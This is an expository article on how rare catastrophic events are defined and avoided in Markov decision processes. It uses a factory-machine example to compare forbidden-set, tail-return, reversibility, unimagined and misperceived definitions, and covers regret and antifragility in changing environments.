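# Rare catastrophic events in Markov decision processes: formal definitions and methods of avoidance

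## Markov decision processes and why averages hide rare disasters

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes are partly random. At each step, the decision-maker, or agent, observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The model was developed in operations research in the 1950s and is now also used in economics, ecology and healthcare. It also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

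The usual aim in an MDP is to earn the highest reward on average. This aim becomes a problem when one possible outcome is extremely rare and extremely harmful. The true average may depend heavily on that outcome, yet an agent can run for a long time without encountering it, and until then its running average will look excellent. Writers on risk often call such an event a black swan, and researchers have proposed several competing definitions of it for MDPs.

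### Taleb's black swan

The term in this sense comes from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) gives a black swan three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, good or bad, and his examples include both the spread of the internet and the war that began in 1914. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable, though nobody predicted it.

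Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. HedgeNordic's *The Thanksgiving turkey-black swan dilemma* (2015) quotes Taleb's example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each feeding strengthens the bird's belief that friendly humans will keep feeding it, so the belief is strongest on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, though the butcher has known the slaughter date all along. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, a fuller text of the same prologue, Taleb makes the same point about the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. He adds that the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for every observer.

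An MDP can express rarity and impact in numbers, but it has no quantity for hindsight. It can represent Taleb's observer only if the modeller separates what is true from what the agent believes.

### The model and its quantities

A factory machine that is either running or broken can be modeled as an MDP small enough to write out in a table. While the machine runs, the operator can choose normal or fast speed. When it breaks, the operator can only repair it.

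| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | normal | 1 | running |
| running | fast | 1.2 | broken with probability 0.0001, otherwise running |
| broken | repair | −10,000 | running |

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list five components of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. The expression P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, so here P(broken | running, fast) = 0.0001. The reward function gives the immediate payoff of an action in a state, so here r(broken, repair) = −10,000.

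"Markov" means that the state must contain everything needed to predict the next state and reward once the action is known, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The machine's ten-thousandth fast step is therefore exactly as risky as its first. If the parts wore out, the state would have to include the wear. The machine's probabilities and rewards also stay the same over time, which makes it a stationary environment. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can arise even in stationary environments.

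A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. In a finite discounted MDP, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Since there is a choice of action only while the machine is running, it is enough to compare two policies, "always normal" and "always fast".

To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The return is the discounted sum:

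G = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Rawat likens the return to what economists call the present discounted value of a stream of payoffs. Since it depends on luck, the standard measure of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state, the value function:

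V^π(s) = E[ G | s₀ = s ], when the agent follows π.

The last quantity matters most for rare events. The visitation probability of a state-action pair is the share of time that a policy spends there:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares sum to one. For an agent that stops after T steps, the correct factor is (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ); Lee and colleagues' formula mistakenly contains the reciprocal, (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives both the discounted version and an undiscounted one, which is the number of visits to a pair over H steps, divided by H, as H grows without limit.

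Value and visitation fit together in one line:

V^π(s₀) = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ d^π(s, a) r(s, a), summing over all pairs.

A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by visitation probabilities. A rare disaster contributes a very small probability times a very large loss.

### What fast running earns

At fast speed the machine breaks once in 10,000 steps on average, so an average cycle has 10,000 fast steps, which earn 12,000, and one repair, which costs 10,000. That leaves 2,000 over 10,001 steps, or about 0.2 per step. Normal speed earns 1 per step. Fast speed therefore earns about 80% less than normal speed on average, even though it earns 20% more on each step without a breakdown.

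With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and the machine running at the start, the always-normal policy has a value of 100 and the always-fast policy has a value of about 21. An operator who believed that the machine could not break would value always fast at 120. Normal speed remains the better choice for every discount factor above roughly 0.2, so running fast is better only for an operator who puts unreasonably little weight on future rewards.

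Running fast is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below about one in 50,000 per step, because the extra reward of 0.2 per step has to cover the expected loss from repairs. The right choice depends on whether the true probability is one in 10,000 or below one in 50,000, and someone who watches the machine for a few thousand steps can't reliably tell which.

### What 5,000 steps of experience teach

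Suppose that many operators each run such a machine at fast speed for 5,000 steps without knowing its failure rate. Steps are independent, and each has a 0.9999 probability of no breakdown, so the probability of no breakdown in 5,000 steps is 0.9999^5,000, or about 0.61. About 61% of the operators therefore never see a breakdown and record 1.2 at every step.

About 30% have seen exactly one. They have earned 6,000 and lost 10,000, an average of roughly −0.8. The remaining 9% have seen two or more and are worse off. Nobody's average is near the true figure of 0.2. Finding it requires pooling the records of the lucky majority and the unlucky minority, and a single operator has only one record.

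A standard learning procedure makes the same error. In the simplest model-based method that Chi and colleagues describe, the learner draws N sample transitions for each state-action pair, estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency, and computes the best policy for the estimated model. With N = 5,000, the estimate of P(broken | running, fast) is exactly zero in 61% of cases, and the computed policy is always fast. The reward function is given and includes the repair cost of 10,000, but the learner multiplies that cost by zero. In the other 39% of cases, the learner chooses normal speed, which is the right policy, but its estimate is at least 1 in 5,000, at least twice the true probability.

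The records also mislead anyone who has to judge the operators. After 5,000 steps, the careful operator at normal speed has earned 5,000, and most of the fast ones have earned 6,000. In a thought experiment in his prologue, Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before September 11, 2001. The doors prevent the attacks, but the legislator gets no credit because people can see only the expense. The careful operator is in the same position, because the accounts don't show the breakdown that was avoided.

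More experience helps, but slowly. An operator needs about 6,900 fast steps for an even chance of seeing one breakdown, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Fast running earns more on average than normal running only if breakdowns are rarer than one in 50,000 fast steps, and concluding this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 fast steps without a breakdown. On average, 30,000 fast steps also earn about 24,000 less than the same number at normal speed.

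### Where the breakdown goes missing

A shortage of data explains part of this. The 61% have no breakdown in their records, although one is possible, and they have no way of noticing the gap. Rawat uses the word "coverage" for whether logged data contain the states and actions that a policy under study would lead to. A log of 5,000 fast steps seems to cover fast running thoroughly, but the fast policy also occasionally leads to a repair, which a log without a breakdown does not include. A simulator can supply the missing data. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally owned their simulators and can generate millions of trajectories at negligible cost. A million fast steps would contain about 100 breakdowns, each of which would cost money in a real factory.

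An operator who knows every number in the table may still choose to risk a breakdown. Suppose fast running earns 2.1 instead of 1.2. Its true average is then about 1.1 per step, better than normal speed, so an agent that maximises expected return will run the machine fast and accept an occasional loss of 10,000. The breakdown has a weight of only about 0.0001 in the average, and a modest gain on the other 9,999 steps in every 10,000 outweighs it. This may be sensible for an owner who can absorb the loss but not for one whom a single breakdown would bankrupt, and the average is the same for both. The second owner needs an objective that gives the worst outcomes more weight than the mean does.

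Because the weight is small, a guarantee of near-optimality can also fail to rule out the worse policy. Theorists often rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as Chi and colleagues do, and then ask for a policy whose value is within a small ε of the best. On that scale a repair has reward 0, a fast step with the original reward of 1.2 has reward 1, and a normal step has reward of about 0.99998. With γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100, and always fast falls short of always normal by only 0.008. A learner with a guarantee of ε = 0.01, one ten-thousandth of that range, may therefore still choose always fast, which loses four-fifths of the machine's income.

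Some agents use a model that excludes breakdowns. For example, if the engineer who writes the control software treats any reading below −1,000 as a sensor fault and has the program discard it, the program still estimates 1.2 per step after a million fast steps and about 100 breakdowns. Neither more data nor a more cautious objective can help, because the program discards the breakdown readings and its model therefore contains no bad outcome to avoid. Simulators have the same weakness, because a simulated machine breaks only if its builder thought of breakdowns and gave them a probability above zero.

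Leaving a state out of a model is equivalent to including it with probability zero. Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to represent a state that a human fails to perceive. They add the state to the human's model with zero probability of reaching it, which leaves the human's decisions unchanged. A learner that estimates probabilities from observed frequencies can make the same exclusion simply because it has not yet seen a breakdown. It assigns breakdowns probability zero and plans as though they were impossible. The first breakdown will correct that estimate if the learner keeps counting, but a zero that comes from a design decision, or from the ways people misjudge rare losses, can persist however many breakdowns occur.

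## Competing formal definitions of catastrophe

Whether a loss counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. A learner that has not yet seen a breakdown, a control program that discards the reading, and an owner who knows the odds and accepts them can all lose 10,000 on the same step. *Dragons, black swans and decisions* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2020) traces how the term "black swan" spread from complete surprises to events that surprise only some people, are unlikely, were believed impossible, or were dismissed as too improbable to worry about. The mathematical definitions of catastrophe differ in much the same way. Some depend only on where the agent ends up or how much it loses, some on whether it can recover, and others on what the decision-maker believed beforehand.

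### A list of forbidden states

The simplest definition is a list. The modeller chooses a set F of state-action pairs, and a catastrophe occurs whenever the agent enters one of them:

(sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some step t.

A safety requirement caps the probability of catastrophe at some small number. *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* (Hammond, 2015) describes how a modeller can split outcomes into a catastrophic set and a non-catastrophic one.

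For the machine, F contains the pair (broken, repair), so every breakdown is a catastrophe. The policy of always running at normal speed never causes one. An operator who will tolerate only a 1% chance of a catastrophe may take 100 fast steps in total before switching permanently to normal speed. The total risk depends as much on the number of fast steps as on the risk per step. Ale and colleagues put the chance that an airliner fails to arrive at one in five million flights, but with their figure of 37 million flights a year, that implies about seven crashes annually (they write nine).

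Defining catastrophe by a list of disastrous states requires knowing which states are disastrous, and often nobody does. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) considers a rover that has to explore unmapped terrain without knowing beforehand which state-action pairs are safe. Its algorithm starts from a known safe set and extends it by trying only pairs that it has already established to be safe. A list also doesn't record severity, so if it includes a repair that costs 100 and one that costs 10,000, both count equally.

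Even a correct list may not settle which behaviour is safe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) construct a small MDP in which two policies take the same first action in the same state. One policy then alternates between two actions and keeps an 80% chance of being able to return to the start. The other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a state it can never leave. Whether the first action is safe depends on which actions follow and how often, so they conclude that safety is a property of whole policies. This is a serious objection to banning certain state-action pairs outright, but a much weaker one to capping the probability of entering F, which already depends on the whole policy.

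### A return in the lower tail

Another approach ignores individual states and judges the total. If G is the return of a run, a catastrophe is

G < c for a chosen threshold c, or G ≤ q_α,

where q_α is the α-quantile of the return, the smallest value x for which Pr(G ≤ x) is at least α. The modeller must choose c or α, fix the length of a run and know how the return is distributed under the policy. In exchange, losses have sizes, and two breakdowns are worse than one. Conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes, builds on the same quantile.

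In a short run, a breakdown is a tail event. A run of 100 fast steps earns 120 if the machine does not break down, and a single repair charged to the run lowers the total to −9,880. The probability of a breakdown is 0.995%, so the 1% quantile is 120. One more fast step raises the probability to 1.005%, and the quantile falls to about −9,879. An inspector who checks the 1% quantile would therefore approve a run of 100 fast steps and reject one of 101, even though the machine is the same.

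Long runs cause the opposite problem. In 10 million fast steps, the machine breaks about 1,000 times, and repairs cost about 10 million of the 12 million it earns. The return is around 2 million, give or take a few hundred thousand, so it almost never falls below zero. With c = 0, such a run almost never counts as a catastrophe, despite the breakdowns and even though normal speed would have earned 10 million. Lee and colleagues argue that rare disasters make thresholds hard to choose, and that constraints should apply to the risks of particular states and actions instead of overall returns.

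Quantile definitions are also odd because every policy has a worst 1% of runs. The "always normal" policy earns exactly 100 in every run of 100 steps, so its 1% quantile is 100 and the formula counts every run as a catastrophe. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe still requires the distribution of returns, and data are scarcest in the tail. Ale and colleagues point out that crashed aircraft lie far from their intended flight path more often than a normal distribution predicts. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution may therefore treat improbable events as impossible.

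### No way back

Hammond notes that engineers call a failure catastrophic when a system breaks down completely and cannot recover. Moldovan and Abbeel formalize this idea using ergodicity. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. There, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", so a learner can try everything and still recover. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and a sensible skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift.

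Insisting on a certain way back would rule out almost everything, because there is nearly always some tiny chance of wrecking the system. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a way back with a chosen probability δ. Suppose that the agent leaves a home state s₀, follows an outbound policy, and receives a recall order at time T. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

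E_β [ Pr( the agent reaches s₀ from s_T by following π_r ) ] ≥ δ.

Here β is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the world's possible transition probabilities. The average is over these possible transition probabilities and over the states the agent may be in when it is recalled.

The same return policy must work in all the possible worlds. Moldovan and Abbeel show why with two equally likely worlds in which the way home takes different routes. Each world has a return policy, but an agent that does not know which world it is in cannot tell which policy to follow. Averaging the worlds does not solve the problem. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a patient agent always gets through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of never getting home.

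Repair always returns the broken machine to running, so every policy is δ-safe even with δ = 1. A breakdown is therefore not a catastrophe under this definition, even if the repair costs a billion, because the formula does not include rewards. Suppose instead that one breakdown in 100 destroys the machine permanently. The always-fast policy then has a one-in-a-million risk of destroying the machine at each step, and the chance that the machine is still recoverable after 5,000 steps is about 99.5%. The policy is safe at δ = 0.99 but unsafe at δ = 0.999.

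The definition can also classify an improvement as a catastrophe, because an upgrade that nobody can undo prevents a return to s₀ just as a wreck does. The classification also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If a single repair would bankrupt the owner, the state ought to include the owner's cash. A breakdown then leads to a bankrupt state that no action leads out of, although the same breakdown is reversible in a model that omits cash.

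Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

### Events that nobody has listed

All of these definitions assume that somebody has written down the possible states. The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to show what happens when nobody has. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) speaks of risk when people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with a die, or from past statistics, as when an insurer estimates the odds of a fire. He speaks of uncertainty when they don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has only his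 own judgement, since there are too few similar decisions to count.

Knight observes that a business can turn risk in this sense into a fixed cost if it knows every possible outcome and its probability and spreads its losses over many ventures. A firm that insured thousands of these machines could charge a premium of about 1 per fast step, and each owner would then earn a steady 0.2 per step. An insurer could not calculate a premium for a one-off prototype.

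Not knowing how likely each outcome is differs from not knowing which outcomes are possible. An MDP can represent unknown probabilities by leaving P unspecified while keeping its list of states. A cautious operator can then use maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Here it selects normal speed without an estimate of the failure rate. Knight mentions unknown possibilities only in passing, when he allows for occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

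Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, build a definition on them. Let χ(x) mean that a given observer can imagine event x. Then x is a black swan, B(x), exactly when the observer cannot:

B(x) ⇔ ¬χ(x).

To imagine an event, in their model, is to be able to work out a response to it. They then prove that black swans occur, using two axioms about events ordered by the size of their consequences:

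- Some event occurs that is so great that the observer can imagine nothing greater.
- For every event that occurs, a greater one occurs as well.

For the proof, by the first axiom there is an event such that the observer cannot imagine a greater one. By the second axiom, a greater event occurs, so the observer cannot imagine it.

The proof is valid, but both of its axioms are doubtful. The second implies that an endless series of ever greater events happens. If an event is a single step of the machine, this is false, because no step costs more than 10,000. Santoli and Siebenbrunner base the first axiom on Turing's halting problem, though they concede that it does not fully extend to what they assume. It is weak even as motivation, because Turing proved only that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Many particular programs do stop,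 including one that solves the two-state machine. The definition does not depend on the proof, but it is broad, since an unimagined event may be harmless or even frequent.

An ordinary MDP cannot contain an event that nobody has imagined, because the modeller has to specify every state. The transition probabilities over those states must add up to one, which leaves no probability for anything else. The reward function and the policy are also undefined for any state outside the model.

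An outside observer can avoid this problem by comparing the true model with the agent's smaller one. Only this observer can use Lee and colleagues' method of adding the missing state with zero probability, because the agent doesn't know what to add. The method also changes the case slightly, since the agent in the enlarged model has an action ready if it reaches the state, whereas the agent that Santoli and Siebenbrunner describe has no response.

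Ale and colleagues separate what nobody knows from what the decision-maker doesn't know but somebody else does. The black swans that astonished the Dutch captain Willem de Vlamingh in 1697 belong to the second category, because the inhabitants of Australia already knew about them. Ale and colleagues also place the booster rocket seals of the space shuttle Challenger there, because technicians and managers miscommunicated about how the seals behaved in the cold. A decision-maker can fill gaps like these by asking other people, but Ale and colleagues see no real way to prepare for what nobody knows.

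Hammond is slightly more hopeful. He doubts that anyone can build a model of all possible models, but proposes an "enlivened" decision tree, which pairs the tree people use today with the richer one they will draw after a surprise. Nobody can draw the richer tree in advance, but it will change the relative values of today's options, which are limited in number. The decision-maker can therefore assign subjective probabilities to the possible revaluations and weight each by what is at stake.

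An operator who has never thought of breakdowns might assign a 95% chance that fast running will prove better by 0.2 per step, and a 5% chance that some unspecified problem will make normal speed better. Normal speed is then the right choice if its advantage in the bad case exceeds 3.8 per step, because 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.05 × 3.8. It is hard to say where the 5% should come from, and Hammond admits that the method still lacks an axiomatic justification.

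### Events that are possible but misperceived

A decision-maker can also have every state on the list and be wrong about one of them. Let r and dπ be the true reward and visitation probability, and let r̂ and d̂π be what the decision-maker believes. A state-action pair is then catastrophic if

r(s, a) is far below r̂(s, a), and 0 < dπ(s, a) < ε while d̂π(s, a) = 0.

The S-black swan of Lee and colleagues is a definition of this type. It uses two distortion functions to turn the true quantities into the perceived ones. To apply it, someone must know both the true world and the false beliefs, and choose cut-offs for "far below" and "rare". It is therefore useful for diagnosis, but the decision-maker cannot use it as a warning, because they would already have dropped any belief they knew was false.

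An operator runs the machine fast, believing that it cannot break and that a repair would cost only 100. In fact, repairs take up about one step in 10,000 and cost a hundred times as much as the operator thinks. The breakdown therefore qualifies as a catastrophe for the operator, but not for the manufacturer, who knows the true table.

An event is an S-black swan only if both conditions hold. The learner that has recorded 5,000 fast steps without a breakdown treats a breakdown as impossible, but it has the right repair cost, so its mistake is not an S-black swan. A loss is also not an S-black swan if the owner knows the breakdown probability and the repair cost but takes the risk anyway.

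### Why expected utility can neglect a rare event

Whether a decision-maker avoids an event classified as a catastrophe depends on how it compares options. The standard criterion is expected utility, which assigns each outcome a utility and takes the average, weighted by probability. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) proves that this criterion is "insensitive to small-probability events" when utility is bounded.

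Suppose that option x has an expected utility m higher than option y, and that all utilities lie between −K and K. Changing the outcomes in an event of probability p changes each option's expected utility by at most 2Kp. If p is below m/(6K), each expected utility changes by less than m/3, so x still ranks above y, however bad the new outcomes are within the bound.

Ignoring breakdowns, a fast step beats a normal one by 0.2. With K = 10,000, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2/60,000, or one in 300,000, and a breakdown rarer than this cannot reverse the ranking. The actual break-even point is about one in 50,000. The formula is stricter because it allows for the worst possible changes to both options at once.

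The result is less damaging than the word "insensitive" suggests. The threshold depends on the two options and on the bound, and a breakdown with a probability of one in 10,000 lies well above it. Expected utility counts that breakdown in full and favours normal speed. Anyone who thinks a loss of fixed size should matter less and less as its probability approaches zero will not see the result as a defect. The proof also fails if losses are unbounded, because a breakdown could then be a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more expensive.

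Chichilnisky does see a defect, and proposes three axioms in place of the usual ones. The criterion must be linear and continuous in the utilities, it must be sensitive to events of small probability, and it must be sensitive to events of large probability. She shows that every criterion satisfying all three has the form

W(x) = λ × (expected utility of x) + (1 − λ) × Φ(x), with 0 < λ < 1.

The unusual part is Φ, a "purely finitely additive measure". Ordinary probability is countably additive, so the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. This rule holds for Φ only with finitely many events, and Φ can give zero weight to every state but positive weight to all of them together. In one of Chichilnisky's examples, the states form an infinite sequence and Φ is the limit of utility along it, so changing the utility of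 any finite number of states does not change Φ.

According to Hammond, Chichilnisky gives rare events and catastrophes more prominence by weakening the monotonicity axiom that earlier theorists added to guarantee countable additivity. This loses countable additivity, which probability theory relies on, for instance to find the probability of an interval by integrating a density. He conjectures that a different framework could keep it, using a separate set of catastrophic consequences, enlivened trees and infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number. Infinitesimal probabilities alone would change little in the machine example. If a breakdown had infinitesimal probability ε, a fast step would be worth 1.2 − 10,000ε, which is still more than 1, so the breakdown would matter only for breaking ties between otherwise equal options.

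Chichilnisky's criterion has a similar limitation in a finite MDP. Over a fixed number of steps, the machine has only finitely many possible histories, each with a positive probability. No possible event has a probability below the smallest of these, so no criterion can meet the small-probability axiom, and there are no events for Φ to apply to.

Her practical example is an electricity company that maximises expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. She says this criterion satisfies the axioms. But if the company adds the two aims with fixed weights, the result is an ordinary expected utility with a fixed penalty for blackouts, and her own proof applies to it.

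### The definitions applied to one breakdown

| Definition | Formal test | What someone must know in advance | What it misses | Is the breakdown a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for some t | The complete list F | The size of the loss; disasters nobody listed | Yes |
| Low return | G < c or G ≤ q_α | The threshold or quantile level, the length of a run, the distribution of returns | Disasters that other earnings offset | Yes in a short run; it can disappear in a long one |
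| No way back | Expected chance of return to s₀ below δ under every return policy | The home state, the recall time, a belief about transitions | Huge losses that are repairable | No, because repair always works |
| Unimagined event | ¬χ(x) | The missing event, which only an outsider can know | Disasters that people foresee; rarity and size | Only for an operator who has never conceived of it |
| Misperceived event | r far below r̂; 0 < dπ < ε but d̂π = 0 | The true model, the perceived model, two cut-offs | Disasters whose cost or probability the decision-maker has right | Only for an operator who thinks it impossible and badly underestimates the cost |

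## Disasters from changing environments and from unchanging ones

The factory machine breaks at the same rate on every fast step, so a break can surprise only an operator who lacks data or misreads them. Real machines also change. If a supplier switches to a weaker alloy, a million safe steps recorded before the switch are no longer reliable evidence of how often the machine breaks. Lee and colleagues observe that most algorithms meant to prevent black swans assume that such changes cause them. They propose a rule for distinguishing these black swans from those that occur in an unchanging environment.

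### Events with a time attached

In a changing environment, an action that is harmless at one time can be disastrous later. Lee and colleagues therefore define an event as a triple (s, a, t) of a state, an action and a time step between 1 and T. Informally, a triple is a black swan if it is rare, very harmful and far from what past experience would suggest.

Suppose that (s, a, t_bs) is a black swan. It is an S-black swan if

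(s, a, t) is a black swan for every t from 1 to T.

The S refers to stationarity. Misperception plays no part in this rule and enters only with the formal conditions that Lee and colleagues add later. They apply the rule to three cases:

- If the environment changes at every step, the event is an S-black swan in a window that contains only the step t_bs. In a longer window the rule gives no definite answer, because the same pair may be harmless one step earlier.
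- If the environment stays constant for a block of steps and then jumps, the event is an S-black swan within its own block.
- If the environment never changes, the event is an S-black swan in every window, and the time can be dropped from the triple.

The formula for the second case has a mistake. It requires every step in a block, including the last, to have the same probabilities and rewards as the step after it. The last step of each block must then match the first step of the next, so the environment never changes.

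Suppose the factory machine gets new bearings every 10,000 steps. The first and third sets cannot fail, while the second set fails with probability 0.0001 per fast step. The machine breaks at step 15,000. An analyst who studies steps 10,001 to 20,000 classifies this breakdown as an S-black swan because breakdowns were rare and costly throughout that period, but an analyst who studies all 30,000 steps does not, because a breakdown was impossible for two-thirds of that time.

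### The choice of window

Lee and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that every black swan is an S-black swan in some time interval. To do so, they choose the interval that starts and ends at t_bs. "Every step in the interval" then means t_bs alone, and the event is a black swan at t_bs by assumption. The same argument would work for any other property, because whatever is true at one step is true throughout an interval containing only that step. The proposition is therefore no evidence that stable environments produce black swans.

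A modeller can also make a changing environment stationary by enlarging the state. If the state includes the step number, "running at step 15,000" and "running at step 25,000" are different states, each with fixed probabilities. Every black swan in the enlarged model is then an S-black swan, although the bearings are the same as before. But the agent then visits each state at most once per run, so it cannot learn from repetition. If the operator can observe the type of bearing, adding that to the state works better.

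Even in an unchanging environment, a black swan remains a black swan at every time step only if its status depends solely on the probabilities and rewards. The informal description also refers to past experience, which accumulates. After an operator has paid for two repairs, a third breakdown is not far from what they would expect from experience, even though the machine has not changed.

### Measuring performance when the world changes

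In a non-stationary MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards carry a time index, P_t(s′ | s, a) and r_t(s, a). The best policy can differ from one period to the next, so an agent that matches the best fixed policy may still be doing badly. Dynamic regret compares the agent with a standard that changes too. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, uses it for online learning, a simpler setting in which an algorithm chooses an action aₜ at each step and incurs a cost ℓₜ(aₜ):

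dynamic regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(uₜ).

The comparator uₜ is usually the best action at step t. Static regret uses a single comparator u for all steps. In an MDP, actions also affect later states, so the corresponding measure compares whole policies. For each episode, it subtracts the value of the policy the agent followed from the value of the best policy under that episode's probabilities and rewards.

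Suppose that the machine runs for 10,000 steps, half of them on unbreakable bearings and half on weak ones. We subtract the expected repair cost of 1 from each fast step on weak bearings, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison. Running fast then earns 1.2 per step on unbreakable bearings and 0.2 on weak ones. Always running at normal speed earns 10,000 and always running fast earns 7,000, so the normal-speed policy has no static regret. Running fast only on unbreakable bearings would earn 11,000, so the normal-speed policy has a dynamic regret of 1,000.

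Jin also needs to measure how much the world changes. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive comparators. Temporal variability is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any action's cost from one step to the next. In this example, both equal the number of bearing changes if the distance between normal and fast is 1, because each change reverses the better choice and shifts the expected cost of a fast step by exactly 1.

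### Antifragility as a concave response

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks, whereas resilient things merely survive them. Jin turns the idea into a condition on dynamic regret. (He is also a co-author of Lee and colleagues' paper, which cites his among those that trace black swans to changing environments.) Suppose that the best action can change only once every K steps. A system is antifragile of order K if its dynamic regret is sublinear, meaning that the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and if for every such sequence

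dynamic regret = h(V).

Here V is the amount of variation, and h is a strictly concave function with values between 0 and V. Strict concavity means each further change adds less regret than the one before. The condition is hardest to meet at K = 1, when the best action can change at every step and an algorithm would need almost perfect foresight.

| Response to change | Regret after 100 changes | After 400 | After 900 |
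|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, √V | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Linear, V/10 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Convex, V²/1,000 | 10 | 160 | 810 |

All three systems lose an average of 0.1 per change over the first 100 changes. Over 900 changes, the average falls to about 0.03 for the concave system and rises to 0.9 for the convex one.

Whether an operator can achieve a concave response depends on how the bearings change. If weak and unbreakable bearings alternate on a fixed calendar, the operator loses money until the pattern becomes clear and very little after that. If the supplier instead tosses a coin before each delivery of bearings, which lasts 100 steps, past deliveries don't help predict the next one. An operator who cannot inspect the bearings then does best to run at normal speed. This forgoes 20 on each unbreakable set, or 10 per delivery on average, so the expected loss over 400 deliveries is four times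 the loss over 100.

Jin's definition requires less than Taleb's word implies. A concave function that is never negative for any V ≥ 0 can't turn downwards, so regret still rises with every additional change, as it does from 10 to 30 in the table. A system can therefore meet the definition without gaining anything from shocks. Concavity alone also guarantees little. A regret of V/2 + (1 − e^−V)/2 is strictly concave and never exceeds V, yet the system keeps losing about half a unit per change indefinitely. The requirement of sublinear regret rules this system out.

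Jin devotes a section to the objection that nobody can meet the definition. For one broad class of problems, the best achievable regret has been shown to grow like V^(2/3) × T^(1/3). This is concave in V when T is fixed, but if changes keep coming at a constant rate, V grows along with T. Ignoring constants, 100 changes in 10,000 steps give a regret of about 464, and 400 changes in 40,000 steps give about 1,857, or four times as much. This response is linear, so it does not meet the definition. Jin answers that such results assume the least predictable changes possible, like those of the supplier with the coin, whereas real changes often follow patterns that an algorithm could exploit.

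He suggests several ways to exploit them. An algorithm could forecast changes, or infer a hidden cause, such as the type of bearing, from recent observations. If there are only finitely many hidden conditions, it can learn what to do in each, and its regret can stay sublinear however often the environment switches between them. Jin concedes that this fails when new conditions keep appearing. He also proposes training on many tasks so that the system adapts to a new one in a few steps, and keeping a stock of varied behaviours so that a damaged robot can switch to another way of moving. Another proposal is to expose the system to deliberate attacks during training, which he compares to vaccination. He would limit experiments to failures the system can recover from, and use simulations where real failures are too dangerous.

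Jin reports no experiments with these mechanisms as routes to antifragility, and he lists practical algorithms, guarantees and benchmarks as work still to do. He also warns that assuming smooth or predictable change can exclude the surprises the system is supposed to handle. Small shocks also help with rare catastrophes only if they contain information about the large shock. If a machine vibrates before it breaks, its operator can learn from the vibration without having to break it, but the machine in the table gives no such warning.

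### Learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a related case about deployed reinforcement learning systems. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when its performance becomes unacceptable. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex for it to reach an optimal policy. They think most deployed systems have more to learn, unlike a program that has solved checkers.

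Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why a deployed system faces a changing world. The system's own actions alter the environment, as when a ride-hailing service assigns a driver and so moves a car across the city. Conditions also change independently of the system, people revise its goals, and situations arise that training did not include. Behdin and colleagues place black swans in this last group and cite Lee and colleagues on events that agents misperceive as impossible. In their own demonstration, a policy trained to control a pendulum fails as rust increases the friction in the pendulum's joint, while a policy that keeps learning maintains its performance.

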